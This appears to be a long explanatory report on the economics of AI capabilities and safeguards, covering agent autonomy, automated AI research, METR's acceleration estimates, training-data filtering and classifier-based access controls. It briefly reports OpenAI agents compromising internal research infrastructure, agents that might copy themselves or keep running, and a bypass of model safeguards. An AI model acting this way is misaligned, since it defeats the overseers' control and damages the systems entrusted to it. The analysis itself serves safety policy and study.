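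Competition should reduce what an independent agent can earn. If agents could easily earn $200 a week for $84 of computing, thousands of people would run them, and the price of the work would fall toward its cost. An independent agent would also be competing with companies that have better models, bulk discounts and legal identities. It might survive on small profits, but it would probably struggle to earn enough honestly to expand. An agent that stole its computing would not face that limit, because it would have far fewer bills to pay.

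### Do customers want agents or tools?

People argued about this long before companies sold AI agents. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity researcher, suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driving to someone else. The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such "tool AIs" would lose to agents that act on their own.

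Half of Gwern's argument is economic. A person who checks every step limits how fast the process can go, and the loss from waiting grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system takes 50 minutes to do a task and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Dropping the check makes the process 1.2 times as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the task takes 5 minutes and the check still takes 10, so dropping the check makes the process three times as fast.

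Gwern also argues that, with enough training, an agent should be at least as good as a tool. It can do anything a tool can by answering the question and taking no further action. It can also choose which data to look at, run an experiment, or spend longer on a hard question, all of which help it find better answers.

Pretraining still supplies much of what models know, and it involves no action, only learning to predict a fixed body of text. One objection is therefore that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that an agent is a fairly thin layer on top of a very large tool. But companies now add a great deal of reinforcement learning because it makes models better at the work customers pay for.

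Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that many separate AI services could meet people's needs without open-ended agents. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a part and another test it, with no single system pursuing its own goal for years. Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that their importance is "assumed, not debated".

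Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues went further in 2025 and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals. It would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, leaving people to decide what to do. It could also check the plans of other AI systems and block any plan that seemed likely to cause harm.

Sales since then support Gwern on the main point. Customers spend much more on agents that write and test programs than on advice about programming. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaign against superintelligence, gives user demand as the reason companies build agents.

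But the agents that sell look a lot like Drexler's services. A customer assigns a task, pays for the tokens and expects the agent to finish. Anthropic bills hosted agents by the active hour, so an agent that kept working after the job was done would add to the customer's bill. Gwern's argument explains why customers remove human checks within a task, but it doesn't show that they want an agent to choose its own tasks or keep running when it's no longer useful.

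The weakness in Drexler's position is that these limits mostly come from the instructions and software around the model. The Automaton puts a general model in a loop and gives it a wallet, and the result is no longer a bounded service. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes the same point about safer designs in general, arguing that anyone who can build a well-behaved system from tools can probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent.

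A Scientist AI would be harder to convert by accident, but nothing like it has sold on the scale of coding agents. The closest systems in commercial use are the safeguard classifiers that block dangerous requests. Companies pay to run them because doing so lets them sell a more capable product. Bengio's proposal may therefore have better commercial prospects as a check on agents than as a replacement for them.

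### Does a lack of customers protect anyone?

No AI company has an obvious commercial reason to train a model to copy itself unasked or resist being turned off, and this lack of demand protects people to some extent. Either behavior would alarm customers, so companies have a reason to train their models to accept being stopped. If these skills required years of expensive targeted training, weak demand could keep them out of reach for a long time.

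The evidence suggests that as agents get better at installing models and keeping services running for paying customers, whether an agent copies itself and keeps itself running depends increasingly on what someone tells it to do, or what it is inclined to do. Zhou and Freeman's results fit this account, because general models could already do the full sequence of steps in a simplified setting.

Some of the remaining obstacles to replication lie outside the model. A company that guards its model's weights can stop the model from copying them, however skilled the model is, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Identity checks are another obstacle, which a service removes if it sells computing to agents without requiring a human account holder. Hobbyists and start-ups can therefore make replication easier without anyone training a model to be better at it.

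Criminals are the most worrying source of demand. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that self-spreading malicious software is already common, and warns that people with few resources may soon be able to launch versions that use AI to adapt to each new target. Criminals would not need a company to sell them such a product, because they could start from an open-weight model that its developer trained for ordinary programming customers.

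Weak demand also means that fewer people are checking whether AI systems can replicate themselves. Customers complain quickly when a coding agent fails or a chatbot invents an answer, but nobody buys self-replication and reports how well it works. Unless AI companies and government institutes keep testing for it, including in small open-weight models, the first good evidence that it works outside a laboratory could come from a system that is already spreading.

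## What happens when the main customer for a dangerous capability is the AI company itself?

Self-copying agents have almost no buyers, but the company that builds an AI capable of AI research is itself a very eager customer for it. The work includes designing a new training method, writing code to test it, running the experiment and finding out why it failed. Few outside customers need much of this, but an AI company needs it every day.

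Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so research that cut those costs by 10% would have saved nearly $1 billion in three months. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, which makes using it efficiently even more valuable. The same research also produces better models, and a company that automates it before its rivals do could pull further ahead.

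Six of the twelve companies whose safety policies METR compared list automated AI research as a dangerous capability. The danger is indirect, because faster research brings forward every other dangerous capability. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress into months.

Testing may not speed up as much as research does. Suppose a dangerous skill is a year of research away and a company needs two months to test a model for it. If research goes twice as fast, the skill arrives in six months. If it goes ten times as fast, the skill arrives in about five weeks, before the company has finished testing the previous model. AI can't speed up some tests much, such as the trial in which beginners spent eight weeks growing cells in a laboratory.

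The extreme form of this process is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people driving each step. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that this might increase the risk of humans losing control. A model could pass a hidden flaw on to its successor, and people might miss it because they were doing less and less of the work. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic believes AI has not reached this point but could do so before most institutions are ready.

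### How much research do OpenAI's agents do?

When OpenAI's staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

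OpenAI described how it measures success in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at their tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and left out those whose outcome the classifier could not establish.

If the November estimate uses the same method, the 46% could be too high for research in general. The tasks with uncertain outcomes may well be the vaguer ones, where agents probably do worse, and staff also choose which tasks to delegate. The rise since March is better evidence than the 46% itself, although staff may have learned over that time which tasks suit the agents.

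An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. At a 23% success rate, delegating saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46% it saves 53 minutes, nearly five times as much, because checking still takes half an hour.

That may help explain why spending has risen so fast. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000. By comparison, employers pay Anthropic less than $1,500 a month for each of the top 5% of its enterprise users. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the true cost is lower, but it could have used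 the same computing to serve customers.

This activity does not necessarily speed up research by the same proportion. In September, OpenAI reported that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and that people set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the main bottlenecks to become computing power and the parts of research that are hardest to automate.

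A simple formula shows how much a bottleneck matters. If coding takes up a share *f* of a project and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If coding takes up half the time on a project, making it ten times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of 1.8, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Researchers can partly get around this limit by changing how they work, for example by running many experiments that take few resources instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa, of METR, has tried to model how much extra code speeds up research at Anthropic, and some METR colleagues disagree with the result.

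### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR measured the pace of progress more directly by looking at the models the research produced. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

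METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The table gives METR's estimates, with 1 meaning no change in pace.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
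| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

All these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but a doubling is much less certain. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the original index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

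*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

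Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

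METR's staff also could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Research often involves deciding which questions are worth asking, and the index provides little evidence of how quickly models are improving at this.

### How Anthropic came to say it had met its threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The threshold applies if the company either observes such a doubling or expects one. Over the course of 2026, Anthropic went from arguing that it was below the threshold to stating that it had met it:

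- **February:** Anthropic's risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the survey's sample size and framing.
- **August:** In its public risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In a private version that METR read, the company estimated a factor just under 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.
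- **November 5:** METR calculated from the private August report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.
- **November 9:** Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 stated that this model had not met the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain.
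- **November 10:** Anthropic told investors in its amended S-1 that it had met the threshold.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible. The safety report assessed a single model, whereas Anthropic based its statement to investors on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

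Basing a warning on expectations makes sense, because a company that waits until it can measure a doubling will have less time to prepare. But outsiders can't check what a company expects. The difference between the two August reports is a more serious problem. An acceleration of 1.97 is practically the same as one of 2, yet the public learned only that Anthropic was below the line. Anthropic then gave its clearest statement in a share prospectus, where the risk of being sued for misleading investors may have encouraged it to be more direct.

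Staff surveys are a particularly weak basis for such decisions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubts that a reported fourfold productivity gain can be taken at face value, and would prefer a third party to survey or interview employees and managers. People who enjoy a tool may overestimate how much time it saves them, and those who own shares in the company that makes it have another reason to be optimistic.

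### What is missing when the seller is also the buyer?

In an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller have different interests. Before a bank lets an agent into its systems, its security staff can test the agent, limit what it can access or refuse to buy it. Inside an AI company, the people who build the model and the people who want to use it answer to the same executives and benefit when the company succeeds. Colleagues can still object, but unlike the bank's staff, they aren't protecting a separate business.

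Outside testing also tends to happen around a launch. METR had to arrange special access to study Anthropic's research, and Anthropic kept the right to redact the results. By contrast, a customer who found a serious fault in a product could usually tell people about it.

Internal use also doesn't require a release, which is when many safeguards take effect. Under the OpenAI policy in METR's comparison, a model rated "High" needs safeguards only before release, so OpenAI could use one in its own research for months before that requirement applied.

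OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows why that period matters. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Checks on customers would not have helped, because the agents did this damage inside the company.

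A company can halt internal work on a model even when there is no launch to cancel, as OpenAI did, but stopping work on one model may do little to slow research overall. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early signs of critical hacking ability. Over the following week, researchers used 59.2% less computing for Astra-class models, but they used more for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, Astra had been taking about a quarter of the researchers' computing, so the total fell by only about 2%.

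An AI company that denies its own researchers a dangerous capability could lose its lead to less restrained rivals, whereas a company that turns away an outside customer loses only one sale. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic has advocated a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agree to stop on the same terms.

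### Is it safer to keep the capability inside?

Internal use has some safety advantages. A company knows who its researchers are and can record what they do, whereas more than a billion people can try to misuse a public chatbot. If a model is very good at hacking or biology, keeping it inside the company for a few months also gives defenders time to prepare. The main remaining dangers are theft of the model's weights, misuse by an employee, and harmful actions by the model itself.

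The same agents can also work on safety. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research, along with cheaper AI and better defenses for critical infrastructure. It hopes an automated researcher could help solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Much safety work is ordinary engineering, such as building systems that monitor agents, and should speed up about as much as other programming.

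Other safety questions are harder to automate because nobody can easily score the answers. A computer can check whether a new training method raises a test score, but not whether a model that behaves well is hiding something. If AI doubled the speed of capability research but made safety research only 1.5 times as fast, safety research would fall another six months behind each year, measured at the old pace. OpenAI warns that it cannot assume alignment will keep up. Its plan is reasonable only if it is willing to slow capability research when safety research lags, which would put it at a disadvantage in the race with other companies.

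### Can customers use the same models for AI research?

A model that speeds up research at OpenAI or Anthropic could also speed up a customer's research. For years, both companies' standard terms have forbidden customers from using their models to develop competing ones. This clause mainly protects sales, since it bans harmless rival chatbots as strictly as dangerous ones and doesn't restrict the company's own research.

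A rule meant for safety would cover dangerous research no matter who does it, make exceptions for vetted safety researchers, and set conditions for the company's own staff. The same test applies to any technical block on frontier AI research in a public model such as Fable 5. If Anthropic's researchers could use an unblocked version for the same work, the block would slow competitors without making research at Anthropic any safer.

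Slowing competitors could still reduce danger if the leading company used its lead to be more careful. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is consistent with either a safety motive or a competitive one, since a method that speeds up its own research would also help a reckless rival. The company's use of the extra time is better evidence of its motive, because extra months of testing would suggest safety and a faster release schedule would suggest competition.

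Blocking AI research would also be difficult in practice. A hospital adapting a small model to its own records and a laboratory training a frontier model may both ask an agent to fix the same training script. The two could usually be distinguished by how much computing they use, but the agent may see only the script. A filter strict enough to stop the laboratory would probably also block many of the programmers who bring in most of the revenue.

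## Can a company sell the useful part of a capability without the dangerous part?

A company has four main ways to withhold a dangerous skill while selling the rest of a model. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, hold the skill back during training, block risky requests, or reserve the full model for customers it has vetted. The method determines who loses the skill and whether the company can give it back to customers with a good reason to use it.

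| Method | How it works | Who loses the skill | Does it survive if people can download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model never reads certain documents | Every customer | Largely, for factual knowledge |
| Reducing a skill during training | The developer tries to keep one skill from improving with the others | Every customer | Probably not for long |
| Safeguard classifiers | A separate AI system blocks or redirects risky requests | Anyone whose requests look risky | No |
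| Trusted access | Vetted customers get a version with fewer blocks | Anyone who doesn't apply or doesn't pass | No |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Text about dangerous biology makes up a small part of what a model reads, so a developer can try to remove it before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch with and without such text. They filtered the data in three steps:

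1. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats.
2. Software searched all the training data for these terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them.
3. For the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. This came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. For a milder version, a small classifier reread the flagged documents in the final stage, and the researchers kept those it judged harmless.

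The milder version removed only 5.0% of the documents in the final stage, which means the classifier labeled nearly half of what the keyword search had flagged as harmless. A keyword search alone therefore removes a lot of ordinary biology. Checking the flagged documents with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues had compared with general ability. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on another version, in which they never saw the options side by side. But they did about as well as the unfiltered model on ordinary tests of knowledge, common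 sense and reading.

The filtered models were also unusually hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text over 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters), and they still had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. Many businesses retrain models on their own documents, so a safeguard of that kind could fail without anyone attacking it.

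In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training, and someone who can run that many can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. Building the original test and its document collection cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

It is unclear how well the result applies to the models companies sell today. The test models were small, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered version could answer half the questions on the original test. A much stronger model may work out the missing facts from the biology it was trained on. Anthropic's models predicted how altered viral shells would behave even though nobody had published the answers. If developers have to remove more and more biology from the training data as models get better at reasoning, filtered models will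 become less attractive to drug companies.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. A person who can already find the right paper gets less uplift from the model, which makes this limitation less worrying. The limitation could also help a company sell to trusted customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the withheld knowledge in a database that the model can consult only when working for those customers. Without such a database, a company that wanted to serve both the public and vaccine makers might have to pretrain two models, which would be very expensive.

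Outsiders can't tell how much AI companies rely on filtering out harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned doing it, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Anthropic (2026) is no more specific about its autumn models, for which it lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods.

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behavior. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when a skill depends on precise knowledge from a small number of documents. While a model can learn rudeness from almost any source, it is unlikely to guess the details of a laboratory procedure without those documents.

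### Holding back one skill during training

Filtering training data is a poor way to keep a model from learning to hack, because so much of hacking skill carries over from ordinary programming. A developer would have to remove much of the code that makes the model worth buying. With Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic tried to intervene later, during training. It says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking skills, meaning it tried to hold them down while other skills improved.

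The programming scores below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, and the hacking scores come from the model's system card.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
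| Complete exploits in Firefox | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Opus 4.7's programming score was 10.9 points higher than Opus 4.6's, while its hacking scores hardly changed, which is what Anthropic wanted. The CyberGym results allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's efforts might have contributed. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the programming score rose by 24.4 points and the CyberGym score by 9. At the same ratio, Opus 4.7's programming gain would have come with about 4 more points on CyberGym, for a score of 78%. It scored 73%, so Anthropic's efforts might account for the 5-point difference.

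However, the same model's score can differ by more than 5 points between reports. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview safety report, gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%, and about a week later Anthropic reported 74%. Cybench is little help in comparing the three models because they all scored near the maximum. In Firefox, Opus 4.7 produced partial exploits in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for Opus 4.6, so at least one hacking skill improved a good deal.

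Comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of Anthropic's efforts to reduce hacking, because the company changed many other things between them. It has not disclosed what those efforts were or how much of them went into the final version. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train two copies of Opus 4.7 that differed only in whether this was done and publish both sets of scores. The ratio taken from Mythos Preview may also be misleading, since nobody outside the company knows how much that model was trained on hacking tasks.

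A company can also leave hacking exercises out of training. Anthropic describes Opus 5, from July, as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its hacking skill to general improvements. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model found flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but exploited them much less. It was close to Mythos 5 at building exploits with two hours per target, but fell behind with six. This suggests that models with strong general ability need almost no specific training to find flaws, but need something more to carry out the hardest attacks.

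But the difference may not last long. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 both came out in September. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, and it also did better at complete attacks. If Anthropic left hacking exercises out of Opus 5.5's training too, general progress made up for their absence within months.

Reducing a model's hacking skill during training also makes the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic invited security professionals to apply for a version of Opus 4.7 with fewer blocks, but removing blocks can't restore a skill the model never learned. A company that expects to sell hacking skill to defenders therefore has a commercial reason to train the skill fully and control who can use it.

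### One model sold as two products

Anthropic took that approach in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Safeguard classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 involves hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the customer gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback and argues that an answer from a good older model is much better than a refusal.

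Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted customers and removes only the blocks that would interfere with each customer's work. Security teams got a version without the hacking blocks. The company planned a separate version for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the hacking blocks. A dishonest biologist would therefore not also get help with hacking.

This arrangement has a large commercial advantage over holding the model back until the classifiers are precise, which Anthropic estimates would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Building the safeguards still drew staff away from other teams, as Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch.

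At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback at all. Yet the model sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Both can be true because biologists account for few of the sessions. Suppose that 2% of sessions come from professional biologists, of whose sessions 90% involve a fallback, compared with 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 2% = 3.8%

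The average fallback rate is well below 5%, even though the product is nearly useless to biologists. If all the biologists left, the average would fall to 2%, and the safeguards would seem to have improved. A company that wants to know how badly its safeguards affect customers should therefore measure fallbacks by profession and count the customers who leave.

Scores on general tests hide the loss in the same way. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5, with fallbacks included, came first on a broad index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. The newest versions, from November, are even closer together. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered Fable's score by less than 1%.

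The gap was larger in September on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two tests contain different tasks, so the smaller gap in November doesn't prove that the safeguards became more precise. Both gaps also understate how often the safeguards were triggered, because the fallback model completes some of the tasks it receives. Security researchers lose much more than either average suggests, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its hacking tests.

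### How the restrictions have changed

Anthropic had to tighten Fable 5's safeguards before it could loosen them. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

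The stricter classifier burdened programmers even though the bypass had given people very little extra capability. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. The case for the stricter classifier is that nobody could be sure the next bypass would be equally harmless.

When Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyday health and educational questions in August, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks had come from such questions and the other 150 from professional biologists, Anthropic could have achieved the whole reduction without allowing any professional requests. Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models that month, except for the first participants in a new access program.

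In September, Fable 5.1 became available for finding software flaws but not for writing exploits. Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to interrupt the average Claude Code session about 60% less often. The safeguards still redirected penetration tests and searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. A program's owner normally has the readable source code, while outsiders often have only the compiled version, so the rule on compiled programs favors owners without checking anyone's identity. It does little for open-source software, whose code everyone can read. Mowshowitz points out that such a rule also favors companies that keep their source code secret.

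Anthropic's access programs have grown too. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organizations in security and biomedical research to apply through expanded programs. The two models cost the same, but vetted customers have to complete paperwork and wait for access.

Customers have pushed for many of these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that addressing customers' concerns, as well as improving the model, could become a standard part of new releases. For example, Anthropic had decided to keep all data sent to its Mythos-class models for 30 days so it could detect misuse spread over many requests. This created a privacy problem for banks and hospitals that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their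 data. After working with more than 100 customers, Anthropic designed a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud servers and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer.

Customers also objected when Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on helping people develop advanced language models. Anthropic then apologized, made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden limit may be harder to get around, but honest customers can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the limit or from the model's lack of ability, and that doubt could lose the company more sales than the limit itself.

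As Anthropic's models improve, some restrictions are spreading to ranges that used to be open to everyone, because the company sets its biology safeguards according to how capable each model is. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which are smaller and cheaper, have the same safeguards as Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader ones that also limit some legitimate research. A biologist without special access can still use a better model every year, but it may be less capable than the models available to colleagues in other fields.

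### Where separation breaks down

False alarms are hard to avoid because so few requests are dangerous. Suppose customers send a company ten million requests a day, and 100 of them are part of an attempt to cause serious harm. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would stop 99 of the 100, along with about 100,000 harmless requests. Only about one blocked request in a thousand would be harmful. The company can't investigate every customer it blocks, and a single block is almost no evidence of bad intent.

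Anthropic deliberately adds to these false alarms. It sets its classifiers to also block requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small weakness in the classifier will then most likely reach only the harmless requests in the margin. A wider margin gives more protection but annoys more customers. The margin seems to have helped so far. Anthropic describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bounty program found no method that worked across a wide range of requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test.

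A classifier can also label every request correctly and still miss a harmful project, because many of the project's steps may be ordinary work. Growing cells, ordering equipment and fixing a script all have innocent uses. A company would have to look at a customer's activity over weeks to notice that the steps add up to something dangerous, which is why Anthropic wanted to keep data for 30 days. Monitoring customers this way improves detection but reduces their privacy, and some will switch to another company if asked to give up too much of it.

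Vetting requires a company to judge who is asking rather than what a request means. That is easier, but organizations contain many people. A program that admits 2,000 organizations with 50 approved users each gives 100,000 people access. Even if only one in 100,000 would misuse it, the company should expect to have admitted one such person. Outsiders could also steal an approved user's password. A vetting mistake is also more serious than a classifier's mistake on the public product, because vetted users face fewer blocks.

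Restricting access can also leave out people who should have it. A small laboratory may lack the staff to complete an application. A defender may not realize it needs access until an emergency, when an approval that takes two weeks would come too late. Mowshowitz was surprised that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had reportedly tried to respond to an incident using only the ordinary commercial version of Claude, without seeking an exemption.

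Open-weight models limit all of these efforts. A classifier runs on the seller's computers, so it does nothing once people can run the model on their own computers. Vetting has no effect when anyone can download the model, and the developer can't recall copies if it later discovers a danger. Filtering the training data is the only one of the four methods that has held up well against retraining, and the evidence for it covers factual knowledge in biology. No method has comparable evidence for removing hacking skill from an open-weight model.

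Open-weight models also limit how long a closed-model company can keep a dangerous skill from attackers. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, blocking a skill today delays attackers' access by about six months. The delay is valuable if defenders use it, for example to patch software. After that, the safeguards still inconvenience the company's customers but provide less and less protection, and the company will come under commercial pressure to relax them.

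### Which capabilities divide most cleanly?

In **biology**, a company can separate biologists from its other customers fairly well, but it is hard to separate safe from dangerous work among biologists, as Fable 5 showed. Filtering offers some protection even if the company releases the model's weights, but vetting has to distinguish vaccine projects from weapons projects. If a company sold only to biologists, almost all its customers would be in the vetted group, so its safety would depend on how well it vets them.

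**Hacking** is harder to divide because the useful and dangerous steps belong to the same job. A model that can find flaws but not exploit them keeps much of its value for ordinary programmers, but defenders also use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Defenders differ from attackers in having permission to test the target. A company can sometimes check for permission directly, for example by asking customers to prove that they control a website before the model attacks it.

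A company can also sell a narrower product such as Claude Security, which lets customers benefit from a Mythos model's skill without open-ended access to the model. Such a product works less well for independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software, work that often benefits everyone.

A filter can do little to separate useful persuasion from the dangerous kind. A sentence recommending a loan can be honest advice or manipulation, depending on whether it is true, what it leaves out and who is paying for it. A classifier that sees only the conversation may not have any of this information. But the AI company can check the standing instructions that businesses give their chatbots. There are far fewer of these than conversations, and an instruction to push sponsored products without being noticed is easy to recognize. Banning such instructions would not affect teaching or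 honest sales. However, the retailers and advertisers who would want to give them are paying customers, so the company has a commercial reason not to ban them.

**Autonomy** can hardly be split into useful and dangerous parts, because the ability to work for days without help is both what customers buy and a source of the danger. A company can still limit what an agent can reach, for example by letting it use only certain accounts and keeping it from controlling its own off switch. These limits lose the company few sales, but they protect people only if whoever runs the agent keeps them in place, and with an open-weight model that choice belongs to anyone who downloads it.

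## When does the market reward caution, and what can rules add?

A company doesn't need a law to make it add a safeguard that its customers want to pay for. CNAS expects demand for safety to vary between markets, mainly because some buyers would suffer more than others if the AI went wrong.

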